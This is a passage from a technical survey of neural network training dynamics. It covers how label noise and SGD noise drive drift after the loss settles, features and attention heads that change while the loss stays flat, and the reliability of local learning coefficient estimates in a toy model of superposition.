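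The network with two weights from the LLC section shows the effect of label noise without any approximation. Its output is $ab$ and its target is 1. If the error on the noisy label is $e$, a step changes $a$ by $-\eta eb$ and $b$ by $-\eta ea$. The new weights satisfy

$$a_{\text{new}}^2-b_{\text{new}}^2=(1-\eta^2e^2)(a^2-b^2).$$

Every step with a nonzero error reduces the imbalance between the weights, whatever the error's sign. With $\eta=0.01$ and label noise of $\pm0.1$, the imbalance halves about every 690,000 steps, and weights that start at (2, ½) drift toward (1, 1). The training loss on the true label, $\tfrac12(ab-1)^2$, fluctuates around 0.0001 at first and 0.00005 at the end.

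The exact LLC is 1/2 along this whole path, but the curvature falls by more than half, and the predicted LLC estimate would fall from 0.45 to 0.40 according to the earlier table for this network. Directed drift can therefore change both the estimate and the Hessian trace while leaving the exact LLC unchanged.

The curvature in this example is $a^2+b^2$, so label noise has the same effect as weight decay. Blanc and colleagues found a similar match when they trained a model to recover a 100×100 matrix of rank 5 from 2,500 measurements. The model represents the matrix as $UU^{\mathsf T}$, and label noise on average favors a small sum of squared entries in $U$, which equals the nuclear norm of $UU^{\mathsf T}$. The training error quickly fell to zero with or without label noise. The test error stayed large without label noise, but with it fell to zero, much more slowly than the training error.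 The model's predictions for new measurements therefore changed while it continued to fit the old ones.

They also fitted two-layer ReLU networks to a few points on a line. Without label noise, the length of the fitted curve, a rough measure of how much it bends between the points, ended near 5.2. With label noise, the network first reached a training loss close to zero and then slowly moved to a curve of length 4.3. Their theorem doesn't directly cover ReLU networks, which have kinks, but a separate argument shows that such a network can lower its regularizer whenever its curve switches between bending up and bending down more often than it needs to fit the data.

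Li and colleagues proved that label noise can improve generalization in a linear model whose coefficients have the form $u_j^2-v_j^2$. Suppose only $k$ of the $d$ true coefficients are nonzero. Starting from large weights, gradient descent without noise needs a number of examples proportional to $d$. With label noise, a number proportional to $k\log d$ is enough, because the noise drives unneeded weights toward zero.

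Their theory assumes that the number of curved directions is the same everywhere on the solution set, so the exact LLC of the training loss is half that number throughout the set, however far the trace falls. In the model with squared weights, the noise drives the weights toward the edge of the region where this assumption holds. Unneeded weights would be exactly zero at that edge, but they only approach zero in the limit.

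Blanc and colleagues point out that fresh label noise is equivalent to ordinary SGD on data with contradictory labels. They suggest, but do not prove, that any data set that remains hard to fit could have a similar effect. The in-context regression transformer trained on such data, but its loss was still falling, and the theory describes training after the loss stops falling.

### Noise that removes units

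Noise can also push a network toward weights that make it equivalent to a smaller network. *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) starts from sets of weights that SGD can't leave. If a unit's incoming and outgoing weights and its bias are all zero, and its activation function maps zero to zero, the gradients for those parameters are also zero. Two units in a layer with identical weights receive identical updates, so they stay identical.

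Noise can attract the weights to such a set because it shrinks as they approach. Imagine a weight that each step multiplies by either 1.5 or 0.5, with equal probability. Its expected value never changes, but one step of each kind multiplies it by 0.75, so almost every long sequence of steps takes it toward zero. In training, the loss may push the weight away from zero at the same time. Chen and colleagues show that, for one weight near zero, the noise wins if

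$$L''(0)+\tfrac12D''(0)>0,$$

where $D$ measures the strength of the gradient noise and grows with the ratio of learning rate to batch size. This can hold even if $L''(0)$ is negative, so SGD can settle at a maximum of the training loss.

The loss can therefore change during such a collapse. In their linear model with noise of amplitude $\zeta$, the network loses any component of the task whose strength is below $\eta\zeta^2/2$. With $\eta=0.1$ and $\zeta=1$, the limit is 0.05. A component of strength 0.02 would disappear, which would raise a loss of the form $\tfrac14(w^2-0.02)^2$ by only 0.0001. Lowering the learning rate to 0.01 reduces the limit to 0.005, so the network can learn the component again. But its weight starts close to zero, and the longer the collapse has lasted, the longer the weight takes to grow back. If the component was noise in the training data, this delay reduces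 overfitting.

Chen and colleagues looked for the effect in two standard image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-18, with smooth activation functions in place of ReLU. At a learning rate of 0.1, the training loss and test accuracy had levelled off by 10,000 steps, but the fraction of independent units kept falling with further training. This fraction leaves out units with very small weights and counts near-identical units once. Networks that trained longer before a cut in the learning rate ended with higher test accuracy. Higher learning rates generally left fewer independent units, as the theory predicts. Changes in batch size had complicated effects, which are harder to explain if the collapse depends only on the ratio of learning rate to batch size.

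Ratzon, Derdikman and Barak (2024), in *Representational drift as a result of implicit regularization*, found a similar decline in active units in a model of navigation. They trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer to predict what a simulated animal would see next as it moved along a corridor. They added Gaussian noise to every weight update, which is different from the sampling noise of SGD. The loss dropped quickly and then stayed roughly constant. Over a much longer time, the fraction of units that responded to at least one input fell, while the remaining units became more informative about the animal's position.

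Ratzon and colleagues repeated the experiment in 1,151 simulations with different tasks, learning rules and noise levels, each with 100 hidden units and 10 million steps. In nearly all of them, the loss settled first and a slow, directed change followed. Stronger noise made units fall silent sooner, but for a given set-up it hardly affected how many stayed active in the end. Under label noise, fewer units fell silent completely, although activity still became sparser. Plain gradient descent without noise produced no change after the loss had settled, so the noise was necessary with that learning rule. The optimizers Adam and RMSprop silenced units even without added noise, and the researchers suggest that the way these methods scale their steps acts as a source of noise.

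"Representational drift as a result of implicit regularization" describes three overlapping phases of learning under noise. The network learns the task, then drifts in a direction that reduces its activity, and finally drifts at random once the loss around its weights can't become any flatter. Pashakhanloo and Koulakov analyze this last phase.

Ratzon and colleagues compared the model with recordings from area CA1 of the hippocampus, where many neurons respond to an animal's location. They chose four data sets in which the animals had spent little or no time in the environment beforehand. In all four, the number or fraction of active cells fell over time, and the average information each cell carried about location rose. Both measures were stable in a fifth data set, from mice with six to nine days of earlier exposure. These results fit a directed phase followed by a random one, but they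 don't show that noise in learning caused the change.

Losing units can change the LLC, depending on how they disappear. In the smooth networks of Chen and colleagues, a unit with $k$ incoming weights and $m$ outgoing weights can contribute up to $(k+m)/2$ to the exact LLC. When its incoming weights $a$ and outgoing weights $b$ are near zero, the unit adds at most a constant multiple of $\|a\|^2\|b\|^2$ to the loss of an otherwise perfect network, so its contribution to the LLC at zero is at most half the smaller of $k$ and $m$. For 100 incoming and 10 outgoing weights, the contribution could drop from 55 to 5 or less. But the weights approach zero without reaching it, so the exact LLC need not change at any finite step, even as the estimate falls.

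A ReLU unit is inactive on the training data if its input is below the threshold for every training example, which can happen while its weights are still far from zero. Small changes to any of its weights then leave the training loss exactly the same, so the unit contributes nothing to the local learning coefficient (LLC). A unit can become inactive at a definite training step. If the network fits the training data perfectly, however, losing the unit doesn't change the exact LLC as long as the remaining units can adjust all the training outputs independently.

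Ratzon and colleagues found that the number of nonzero Hessian eigenvalues, which counts the curved directions, closely tracked the fraction of active units as both fell. Half that number is a lower bound on the exact LLC, so the LLC could have fallen too, but they did not estimate it. They illustrate drift toward flat regions with the loss $x^2y^2$, which also shows why the eigenvalues alone can't determine whether the LLC falls. Noise drives the weights along one of the two lines of zero loss toward the crossing, where both curvatures vanish, but the exact LLC is 1/2 all along the line, including at the crossing.

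## Features and attention heads that change before the loss does, or without it

Most of the changes described so far came after a network had learned its task, but transformers trained on sequences can also change internally earlier, while the loss is still high and barely moving. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on ten tasks: binary addition, binary multiplication, a two-stage majority vote, two problems about lists and five about graphs. No network was trained on the same example twice, so it could not improve by memorizing.

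For each computing budget, the researchers tried many model sizes and training settings and kept the lowest validation loss, the loss on held-out examples. In six of the tasks, this loss hardly improved over a wide range of budgets and then dropped steeply. Before the drop, it was roughly constant for addition, the majority vote and the two list problems. It fell gradually for multiplication and for breadth-first search, which visits the points of a graph in order of their distance from a starting point. The loss also showed a slow and a fast phase within single training runs.

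### Quiet features

Naidu and colleagues used linear probes to see what the networks were learning in the slow phase. These are simple models trained to predict a quantity from a network's hidden activity. The quantities were intermediate results of standard algorithms, such as the carry in addition or the queue of points that breadth-first search has yet to explore. They trained the probes on 10,000 held-out examples, tested them on 1,000 others, and used a network with random weights as a baseline.

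Several of these results became readable before the loss dropped, and the researchers call them quiet features. The carry became readable at early positions first. Other features appeared only in the fast phase, such as the largest sum of any stretch of numbers ending at the current one, which a standard algorithm for one of the list problems tracks.

Naidu and colleagues suggest that the loss stays flat because the tasks are all-or-nothing. In binary addition, for example, each output bit is 1 if an odd number of three bits are 1: the two input bits at that place and the carry. Suppose a network computes the carry and uses one input bit but not the other. The unused bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the output bit is too. The network's lowest possible loss on the output bit is then $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, the same as for guessing.

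The average loss could also hide some real progress. A 16-bit sum has 17 output bits, and going from a guess to certainty on one of them would lower the average by only about 6%, which is easy to overlook on a curve that later falls by many orders of magnitude. Separate loss curves for each position would show whether a feature with no visible effect on the average was already lowering the loss at the position where it first appeared.

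Naidu and colleagues also tested whether trained networks use these features. If a probe reads the hidden activity $x$ through weights $w$ and an offset $b$, they replaced $x$ with

$$x^* = x-\frac{w\cdot x+b}{\|w\|^2}\,w,$$

the nearest activity at which the probe gives even odds. For comparison, they removed random directions.

| Task | Feature | Loss before | Feature removed | Random direction removed |
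|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, 16 bits | carry | $7.5\times10^{-10}$ | 0.031 | $7.8\times10^{-10}$ |
| Addition, 16 bits | next bit of the first number | $7.5\times10^{-10}$ | $7.5\times10^{-10}$ | $8.5\times10^{-10}$ |
| Addition, 32 bits | next bit of the first number | $1.5\times10^{-10}$ | 0.79 | 0.00004 |
| Multiplication, 16 bits | carry | 0.012 | 0.066 | 0.012 |
| Breadth-first search, 11 points | queue | 0.0011 | 0.13 | 0.0046 |

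Removing the carry or the queue did far more damage than removing a random direction. Removing the next bit of the first number had a large effect in 32-bit addition but none in 16-bit addition, so a probe can find information that the network doesn't depend on.

These tests show that networks that already have a low loss need the carry, but not that they still use the representation that first appeared in the slow phase. Many quiet features again became harder to read at the largest computing budgets. Naidu and colleagues think the networks may have switched to other representations, but did not investigate this.

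### A feature with an outgoing weight of zero

A feature can also have no effect at all on the output and still change what the network learns next. Wang (2026), in *Dynamics of Hidden Learning Structure*, proves this for a network $f_0$ with added features $\phi$ and outgoing weights $A$:

$$f(x)=f_0(x)+A\,\phi(x),\qquad A=0.$$

The output is the same for every input, whatever $\phi$ computes. But the gradient for $A$ is the product of the features and the slope of the loss with respect to the outputs, so it depends on $\phi$. If only $A$ trains, one gradient step of size $\eta$ changes the outputs on a batch by

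$$\Delta Z=-\eta\,\Phi\Phi^{\mathsf T}D,$$

where $\Phi$ lists the features of each example and $D$ lists the slopes.

Take two training examples with targets 1 and −1, and a network that outputs 0 for both. With a loss of half the sum of squared errors, $D$ is (−1, 1). Adding a single feature gives:

| Feature on the two examples | Outputs now | Loss now | Gradient for the outgoing weight | Outputs after a step of size 0.1 | Loss after |
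|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 1 |
| (1, −1) | 0, 0 | 1 | −2 | 0.2, −0.2 | 0.64 |

Before the step, no test of outputs could distinguish the two networks. The exact LLC can't distinguish them either, because it is defined only at a minimum and the second network isn't at one. An LLC estimate would be lower for the second network, since the sampler can move downhill from it. But by Cai's analysis of sloping losses, that difference is an estimation error, not a sign of greater degeneracy.

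The quiet features in the algorithmic tasks probably weren't this silent. The gradient reaches the weights that compute $\phi$ only through $A$, so while $A$ is exactly zero, the loss can't train those weights to compute a useful feature. A carry feature that develops during ordinary training therefore probably affects the outputs slightly, or develops as part of something else that does.

Wang installs neutral features on purpose and does not report them arising in training. In a related result, changing the last layer's weights only in directions that the hidden activity on the current examples doesn't use leaves the outputs on those examples unchanged. The change can still alter the gradients that earlier layers receive, because these pass back through the changed weights.

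Wang also tried two interventions based on this theory in Qwen2.5-32B, a language model with 32 billion weights. One repaired old abilities through the last layer, and the other renewed a small set of trainable weights. In two training runs, combining them produced more exactly correct answers than using either alone. Such interventions can therefore affect later learning in a large model, though renewal can change the model's function immediately because it may replace weights already in use.

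### Splitting the loss by token and by weight direction

Per-token loss can reveal changes that an average hides, but a single token may depend on several skills that the network learns at different times. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, therefore split each token's change in loss by the direction in which the weights moved. They call the method POLCA, short for Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation. If the weights move by $\Delta w$ between two checkpoints, the share of the change in a token's loss $\ell$ that belongs to a direction $b$ of length one is approximately

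$$(b\cdot\nabla\ell)\,(b\cdot\Delta w),$$

plus a small correction for curvature. The first factor is the slope of the token's loss along $b$, and the second is how far the weights moved that way.

For instance, movement in one direction might lower a token's loss by 0.3 while movement in another raises it by 0.3. The token's loss would stay the same, but POLCA would show both changes. Opposite changes on two different tokens are visible in the per-token losses even without POLCA.

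The researchers choose one direction at each of a series of checkpoints. They take the direction in which the average loss has the greatest curvature, making each new direction perpendicular to the earlier ones. They then add up the changes along each direction over training and group tokens whose cumulative curves have similar shapes.

They first applied POLCA to a transformer with 9 million weights that added three-digit numbers. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves largely separated the digit positions but did not isolate the tokens that involved a carry, which made up at most 51% of any group. With POLCA, such tokens made up 97% of one group.

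The average loss levelled off at about step 1,000. Kangaslahti and colleagues count a "hidden breakthrough" when a group's curves bend most sharply, on average, after that point. They found one in 35.5% of the POLCA groups and in none of the groups based on ordinary loss curves. The share was 3.1% when they used random directions instead of high-curvature ones, so the choice of directions matters. Every curve has a sharpest bend somewhere, and the definition sets no minimum size for it, so a slight late bend counts as much as a large drop.

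The second model had 40 million weights and was trained on English Wikipedia. Of 26 directions along which the average loss fell overall, 22 had at least one group with a simple grammatical description. One group contained cases where "to" or "from" follows the first clause of a sentence. Along another direction, one group contained noun phrases that rename a preceding noun, and another contained similar phrases, such as items in a list. As one group's loss fell, the other's rose. The falls were generally larger than the rises, so they only partly cancelled out.

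The study probably misses some cancellation because, for each direction, it discards tokens whose loss rises overall due to movement in that direction. This removed nearly half of the tokens in the arithmetic model and just over half in the English one.

Kangaslahti and colleagues stress that the loss curves of these groups stay smooth while the curves for single directions change suddenly. But the group curves are averages or medians over many tokens, which can look smoother than the curve of any one token. In their study of stepwise token learning, Wang and colleagues found that the loss on single tokens dropped sharply, and that the drop for a given token came at about the same point in different runs. POLCA finds structure that per-token loss curves can obscure, but these experiments don't show that structure appearing while the loss on each token is constant.

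### Attention heads that take over one another's roles

The Pythia models are a family of language models with saved checkpoints from throughout their training. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, studied circuits in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights over 300 billion tokens of training. They used four tasks:

| Task | Example | Measure of success |
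|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" → Mary | logit of "Mary" minus logit of "John" |
| Pronoun | a question about Paul → "he" | logit of "he" minus logit of "she" |
| Later year | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" → a number above 32 | probability of valid years minus probability of invalid ones |
| Verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" → "are" | probability of verbs that agree minus probability of those that don't |

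After a model had learned a task, its score generally stayed level or rose, apart from small fluctuations, but the attention heads that performed the task kept changing. In the model with 160 million weights, one head began copying the correct name in the indirect-object task after about 4 billion tokens, then abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Near the end of training, the main "successor" head, which raises the probability of the next item in a sequence such as the days of the week, lost that behavior as the same behavior grew stronger in another head.

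The first successor head was in layer 5 and its replacement was in layer 11, so the computation moved to a different depth of the network. Relabeling heads within one layer can't explain this move. Those heads can swap places without changing the function because their outputs are added together.

The overall method for the indirect-object task was much steadier. Some heads detect the repeated name, others use this information to steer the name-copying heads toward the other name, and another group lowers the probability of the repeated one. Tigges and colleagues disrupted the connections between these groups and measured how much of the total effect ran through the expected heads. The share was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that directly produce the answer. Once the circuit had formed, the share stayed stable in the models they tested, which had 160 million to 2.8 billion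 weights.

The score that stayed steady here covers only a narrow task. It is the difference between two names' logits, which doesn't determine either name's probability, so the loss can change while the score stays the same. Suppose "Mary" has a logit of 5, "John" has 2 and the only other word has 4. The score is 3 and the loss on "Mary" is 0.35. If the logits for "Mary" and "John" drop to 3 and 0 while the other word's stays at 4, the score is still 3 but the loss rises to 1.33.

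The cause of the handovers is also unknown. Tigges and colleagues mention self-repair as a possible reason for the steady scores. In self-repair, other parts of a network compensate when one part fails. Larger models generally had more stable circuits, but the pronoun circuit could change significantly even late in training. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) compared training runs of a smaller Pythia model, with 14 million weights. Heads that attend to the previous token emerged at roughly similar checkpoints in each run. This result doesn't show whether other heads later replace them.

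These cases differ in what stayed constant:

| Case | Average loss | Loss on single tokens | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet features | roughly flat in four tasks, falling slowly in two | not reported separately | may have changed slightly |
| Installed feature with zero outgoing weight | exactly constant | exactly constant | unchanged until the next update |
| POLCA, arithmetic | nearly level after step 1,000 | shown only as group medians, which change smoothly | changes |
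| POLCA, English | changes smoothly | shown only as group averages, which change smoothly | changes |
| Head replacement in Pythia | not held constant; task scores steady | not reported | not compared beyond the tasks |

Only the installed feature, which was constructed deliberately, leaves every per-token loss exactly constant. Even constant per-token losses would not prove that the function or the mechanism had stayed the same, as the opening section explained.

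### Susceptibilities

A measure of how each token's loss responds when the weights change can differ even where the losses themselves are equal. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, propose one such measure, the susceptibility. Suppose that a particular next token becomes slightly more common after a given text. This changes which weights the LLC sampler favors, and so changes the average rise in loss when the weights of one component, such as an attention head, vary. The susceptibility is the rate of that response. It can be estimated without changing the data, because it equals

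$$\chi=-\,\mathrm{Cov}\bigl(\varphi_C,\ \ell-L\bigr).$$

Here $\varphi_C$ is the rise in average loss when only component $C$ varies, $\ell$ is the loss on the token, and $L$ is the average loss. Apart from constant factors, $\chi$ approximates how fast the component's refined LLC estimate changes as the token becomes more common.

A component with one weight shows what this adds to per-token loss. The following calculation is a simplification that varies only this weight. Let the average loss have curvature $h$ at its minimum, and let the token's loss have curvature $k$. With the sampler settings defined earlier, the weight has variance $1/(n\beta h+\gamma)$, and so

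$$\chi=-\frac{h\,(k-h)}{2\,(n\beta h+\gamma)^2}.$$

The formula compares how much the token depends on the weight with how much the average token does. It doesn't include the current loss on the token.

The two ways of computing a maximum from the opening section make a direct test. Each uses one hidden unit, and both give zero error on every input. Take the unit's outgoing weight as the component, use the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) as data, and set $\gamma$ to zero. In units of $1/(2(n\beta)^2)$, the susceptibilities are:

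| Formula | Input (0, 1) | Input (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| $a+\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a)$ | −1 | +1 |
| $b+\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)$ | +1 | −1 |

The signs reverse even though the function and every individual loss are the same, so susceptibilities can detect a change of mechanism that does not appear in the per-token loss.

Baker and colleagues interpret a negative susceptibility as a sign that a component promotes the token, and a positive one as a sign that it suppresses the token. The positive values in the table, however, occur because the unit is inactive on those inputs, so a positive susceptibility alone doesn't prove that a component suppresses a token.

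They applied the method to the 3-million-weight language model whose LLC stages were described earlier. In each layer, a single pattern shared by all the heads accounted for at least 95% of the variation in susceptibilities. The second pattern accounted for just 1.8% in the first layer and 0.4% in the second, but in all four training runs they examined, it separated the heads in the circuit that continues repeated phrases from the other heads.

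*Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) tracked the same model's susceptibilities through training. Susceptibilities for repeated phrases began to rise slowly around step 2,000, then quickly sometime before step 10,000, as the circuit formed. The maps also showed an unexpected structure that distinguishes spaces by how many spaces precede them. A later study, *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026), used susceptibilities to identify the 14-million-weight Pythia model's responses to hundreds of token patterns.

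The main analyses in *Structural Inference* and *Embryology of a Language Model* do not hold per-token loss constant. Baker and colleagues report a very small correlation between susceptibilities and per-token losses, so the two measures carry different information. But that correlation is across tokens, and it doesn't show that a token's susceptibility changes during training while its loss stays the same.

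A test could compare pairs of checkpoints on tokens whose losses differ by less than a set margin. If the susceptibilities of those tokens changed by more than they vary between repeated sampling runs, the network's response to changes in its weights would have shifted while per-token loss stayed nearly constant. Comparing the full output distributions would then help to distinguish a change in function from a change in mechanism. The sampler settings would also matter, because in the one-weight formula, rescaling the weight leaves $\chi$ unchanged only when $\gamma$ is zero. With strong localization, a network that had only rescaled the weights inside a head could appear to have reorganized.

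## A toy model in which the local learning coefficient moves although no circuit forms

LLC estimates fell while networks learned modular addition and while a transformer shed unneeded dimensions. Before we treat such a change as a sign of reorganization, we need to know whether the estimate also changes when nothing is reorganizing (a false alarm) and whether a reorganization can leave it unchanged (a miss). Superposition means storing more features than a layer has dimensions. The toy model of superposition is good for checking this because its internal arrangements are simple enough to draw.

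### Six features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues introduced the model in 2022. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, studied a version that passes six features through two hidden units and tries to reconstruct them:

$$\hat x=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\mathsf T}Wx+b).$$

Each column of $W$ is an arrow in a plane, one per feature. Only one feature is active at a time, with a size $\mu$ between 0 and 1. When feature $j$ is active, output $i$ is $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mu\,W_i\cdot W_j+b_i)$, so a feature leaks into another feature's output if their arrows are less than 90 degrees apart. Four arrows at right angles store four features perfectly and lose the other two. Five evenly spaced arrows are 72 degrees apart, so their features leak, but biases of −0.28 suppress the leak unless $\mu$ is above about two thirds.

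| Arrangement | Squared error | Exact LLC |
|---|---|---|
| Five arrows, sixth output always 0 | 0.0687 | 7 |
| Five arrows, sixth output always 1/12 | 0.0618 | 8.5 |
| Six arrows | 0.0482 | 8.5 |

Each LLC here is half the number of independent directions in which changing the parameters changes the loss. The network has 18 weights and biases, and rotating all the arrows together never changes the loss, which leaves 17 directions and an LLC of 8.5. In the first row, the sixth arrow and its bias can also vary slightly without changing the loss. These account for three more directions, which leaves 14 and lowers the LLC to 7.

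Even the exact LLC is therefore an imperfect guide to what the network stores. It rises by 1.5 when the network starts to output the average value of the missing feature (1/12), but doesn't change when the network starts to store that feature properly. Chen and colleagues saw SGD reach the average-value solution, but did not see it go from five arrows to six.

In their training runs, the loss fell in steps, and the LLC estimate jumped at each step. With hand-picked sampler step sizes, the estimates for the three arrangements were 7.7, 9.9 and 9.0, with standard deviations between 0.6 and 1.3. With the same sampler settings for every checkpoint, some estimates for higher-loss arrangements were negative, although Chen and colleagues report that the estimates were still in the correct order.

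### A clean jump in a quarter of the runs

In a 2026 forum post that was not peer reviewed, a single author tested whether the estimate tracks such changes reliably. The author trained the toy model with 20 random seeds at a sparsity of 0.7 and followed the effective rank of $W$, a continuous measure of how many directions it uses. Only about a quarter of the runs showed the expected pattern, a plateau near 1.81 followed by a jump to 2.00. With 20 seeds, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 49%.

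When the jump in rank was clean, the LLC estimate at that point was consistently higher than at random points in the same run. But the features had emerged much earlier, around step 700, so the high estimate did not coincide with their appearance.

The author then varied the sparsity. At a sparsity of 0.3, the network stored exactly two features, which fit into two dimensions without superposition, and no jump occurred. Yet the LLC estimate changed about three times as much over training as it did at 0.7. The author concludes that this falsifies the claim that changes in the LLC track circuit formation.

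I think the evidence supports the narrower claim that the total change in the estimate over a run doesn't show that this kind of transition took place.

The finding of a higher estimate at clean jumps still holds. The write-up does not define the change it measures or give the sampler settings. There appears to be no direct replication or published reply.

Effective rank is also a weak marker for the event. On one common definition, a value of 1.81 means that $W$ already uses both directions, one about 2.6 times as strongly as the other. Arrows that form a regular polygon use both directions equally, so the effective rank is exactly 2 for four, five or six arrows. It therefore can't detect the changes for which the exact LLCs are known.

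The closest independent evidence comes from *Toy Models of Superposition 2*, in which Neubauer and Assis ran the model with 200 seeds for each sparsity and type of starting point, about 4,000 runs in all. Solutions with a lower loss tended to have higher LLC estimates, in line with the 2023 result. Results varied between seeds, and many runs from random starting points got stuck with one or more features permanently switched off. At a sparsity of 0.426, some networks that started with six arrows slowly rearranged their biases and reached a new loss level late in training. The inputs in this study were all-or-nothing, which may matter, but its results suggest that a network trained on dense data can still change late in training.

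### What else can move the estimate

Neubauer and Assis warn against comparing LLC estimates across sparsities. A single feature shows why. Suppose one weight $w$ stores it, so that the output is $w^2x$, and suppose the feature is zero with probability $S$ and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1. The loss and its curvature are

$$L=m(1-w^2)^2,\qquad L''=4m(3w^2-1),\qquad m=\frac{1-S}{3}.$$

Reducing the sparsity from 0.7 to 0.3 raises $m$ from 0.10 to 0.23, which multiplies every curvature by 2.3. If the curvatures are far below the sampler's threshold $\gamma/(n\beta)$, the estimate also grows by a factor of about 2.3. At a checkpoint on a slope, the error from the slope grows with the square of the gradient, by a factor of 5.4. The threefold difference in the forum study lies between these two factors, so the change in the data could have produced it even if the networks were organized in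 the same way.

The formula also shows that the curvature more than doubles, from $3.7m$ to $8m$, as $w$ grows from 0.8 to 1, although the network stores the same feature throughout. Growing the weights changes the toy model's output because $W$ appears twice. The earlier rescaling examples showed that weights can grow without changing the output in networks with separate incoming and outgoing weights.

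The sampler's step size $\eta$ adds an error of its own. For a quadratic loss with curvature $h$ and exact gradients, finite steps multiply the variance of the samples by

$$\frac{1}{1-\eta(n\beta h+\gamma)/4}.$$

If $\gamma$ is negligible, a steep direction that should contribute 0.5 to the estimate contributes 0.67 when $\eta n\beta h=1$ and 1.0 when $\eta n\beta h=2$. Doubling the curvature can therefore be mistaken for added complexity.

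Samples can also escape to a better solution. Take the network with five arrows whose sixth output is always 0, and suppose the samples drift to the version that outputs 1/12 instead. With 5,000 examples and the usual $\beta$, the drop in loss of 0.0069 subtracts about 4.1 from the estimate. The sampler would return about 4.4, which is believable but wrong, since the exact LLCs of the two solutions are 7 and 8.5. Chen and colleagues discarded any chain in which more than 5% of samples had a loss below the starting value. Here only about 4% would, so they would have kept the chain.

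### How accurate are the samplers?

The earlier tests on deep linear networks used the smallest LLC among all solutions as the exact value. In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) instead constructed solutions whose own LLC they could calculate. They compared five samplers on networks with up to about 100 million weights for the most degenerate solutions and up to about 10,000 for typical ones.

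Plain SGLD was accurate on average only at step sizes where a significant fraction of its runs diverged. Two variants that adapt the step size for each weight, based on the optimizers RMSProp and Adam, were accurate over a wider range of step sizes. They also ordered pairs of networks correctly more often, which matters more than absolute accuracy when comparing checkpoints.

SGLD's estimates of the local learning coefficient were accurate at typical solutions but consistently too low at the most degenerate ones, while the adaptive samplers' estimates were too high at typical solutions. Either bias could exaggerate the drop in the coefficient when a network moves from a typical solution to a more degenerate one.

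Hitchcock and Hoogland prefer the RMSProp version partly because its failures are easy to notice. When they estimated the LLC of single attention heads in a four-layer transformer, it returned no number if the step size was too large, whereas SGLD could return a plausible but wrong one. Nobody knows the true LLC of those heads, so this test shows that the RMSProp estimates are more consistent, not that they are correct.

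There is also no proof that any of these samplers should work here. The standard guarantees require a limit on how fast the gradient grows away from a solution, and in a linear network with several layers it grows faster than that. Hitchcock and Hoogland treat why the samplers succeed near a solution as an open theoretical problem.

### Patterns too weak to register

A network can build a circuit for a rare pattern and barely change the estimate. Suppose a circuit has 100 independent weights that matter only when the pattern occurs, each with a curvature of 1 on those inputs. The average loss then has a curvature equal to the pattern's frequency in each direction. With the threshold of 0.2 from the in-context regression transformer, the quadratic formula predicts:

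| Frequency of the pattern | Contribution to the exact LLC | Contribution to the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 50 | 16.7 |
| 1 in 100 | 50 | 2.4 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50 | 0.25 |

Repeated estimates for that transformer had a standard deviation of 4.2, so only the first circuit would stand out clearly from the noise. Measuring the loss on text where the pattern is common, as the data-refined LLC does, would make the other circuits easier to detect.

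In *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, Chen and Murfet (2025) prove a related result for language data. They break the data into modes, which are patterns linking contexts to continuations. In a large collection of text, one strong mode links "in response", "in order" and "were subjected" to the next word "to". If two words occur only together, the strength of their mode is the square root of their frequency.

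The theorem compares LLC estimates on the full data with estimates on data from which the weak modes have been removed. Let $A$ bound the difference between the two loss gradients and $B$ the difference between the two losses. Both are small if the network has not learned the weak modes and has little gradient toward learning them. With a constant step size and enough data, the estimates then differ by at most about

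$$\frac{n\beta\,QA}{\gamma/(n\beta)-M}+2n\beta B,$$

where $Q$ bounds the size of the loss gradient and $M$ bounds the curvature.

The bound requires $M$ to be below $\gamma/(n\beta)$. This limit is 30 for settings used on a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights, but Chen and Murfet cite a largest curvature of about 150 for a small trained image classifier. By the quadratic formula, the condition also means that every direction contributes less than half of its full value to the estimate. The proof therefore covers only samplers that stay very close to the starting weights, though the insensitivity may hold for other samplers too.

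Chen and Murfet conclude that $\beta$ acts as a resolution setting, because raising it lets rarer patterns contribute. They also suggest why estimates can be useful at checkpoints that are not minima of the full loss. Such a checkpoint may be close to a minimum of the loss on the patterns the network has already learned.

### Controls for a claim about the LLC

If an event occurs in a quarter of training runs, researchers need 11 seeds to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. They also need to define the event before looking at the LLC curves. Otherwise they may call a jump "clean" because the estimate happened to rise there.

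The best comparison is with runs that differ only in lacking the jump in rank. About 15 of the forum study's 20 runs at sparsity 0.7 had no clean jump, so they could serve this purpose. Comparing their LLC estimates with those of the other five or so at matched training loss would avoid the change in data that complicates the comparison with sparsity 0.3. If the estimate rises equally in both groups, the jump in rank doesn't explain the rise.

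An independent measure has to be able to detect the change. In the toy model, counting the long arrows and checking the biases would distinguish the arrangements that effective rank can't. *Measuring Structure Development in Algorithmic Transformers* describes a similar problem in a transformer trained without weight decay. Rank stayed constant during training, while the LLC fell and the attention heads specialized in different parts of the vocabulary. Deleting a component and checking which outputs get worse is a more direct test of mechanism than either rank or the LLC.

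Finally, the result should hold across a range of values for $\beta$, $\gamma$ and the step size, with each choice of settings used at every checkpoint. Repeated sampling from one checkpoint shows how large a change must be to exceed the noise. Researchers can detect escapes like the one above by running gradient descent from both the checkpoint and the sampler's last position. In that example, the first run would stay at a loss of 0.0687 and the second would settle at 0.0618.
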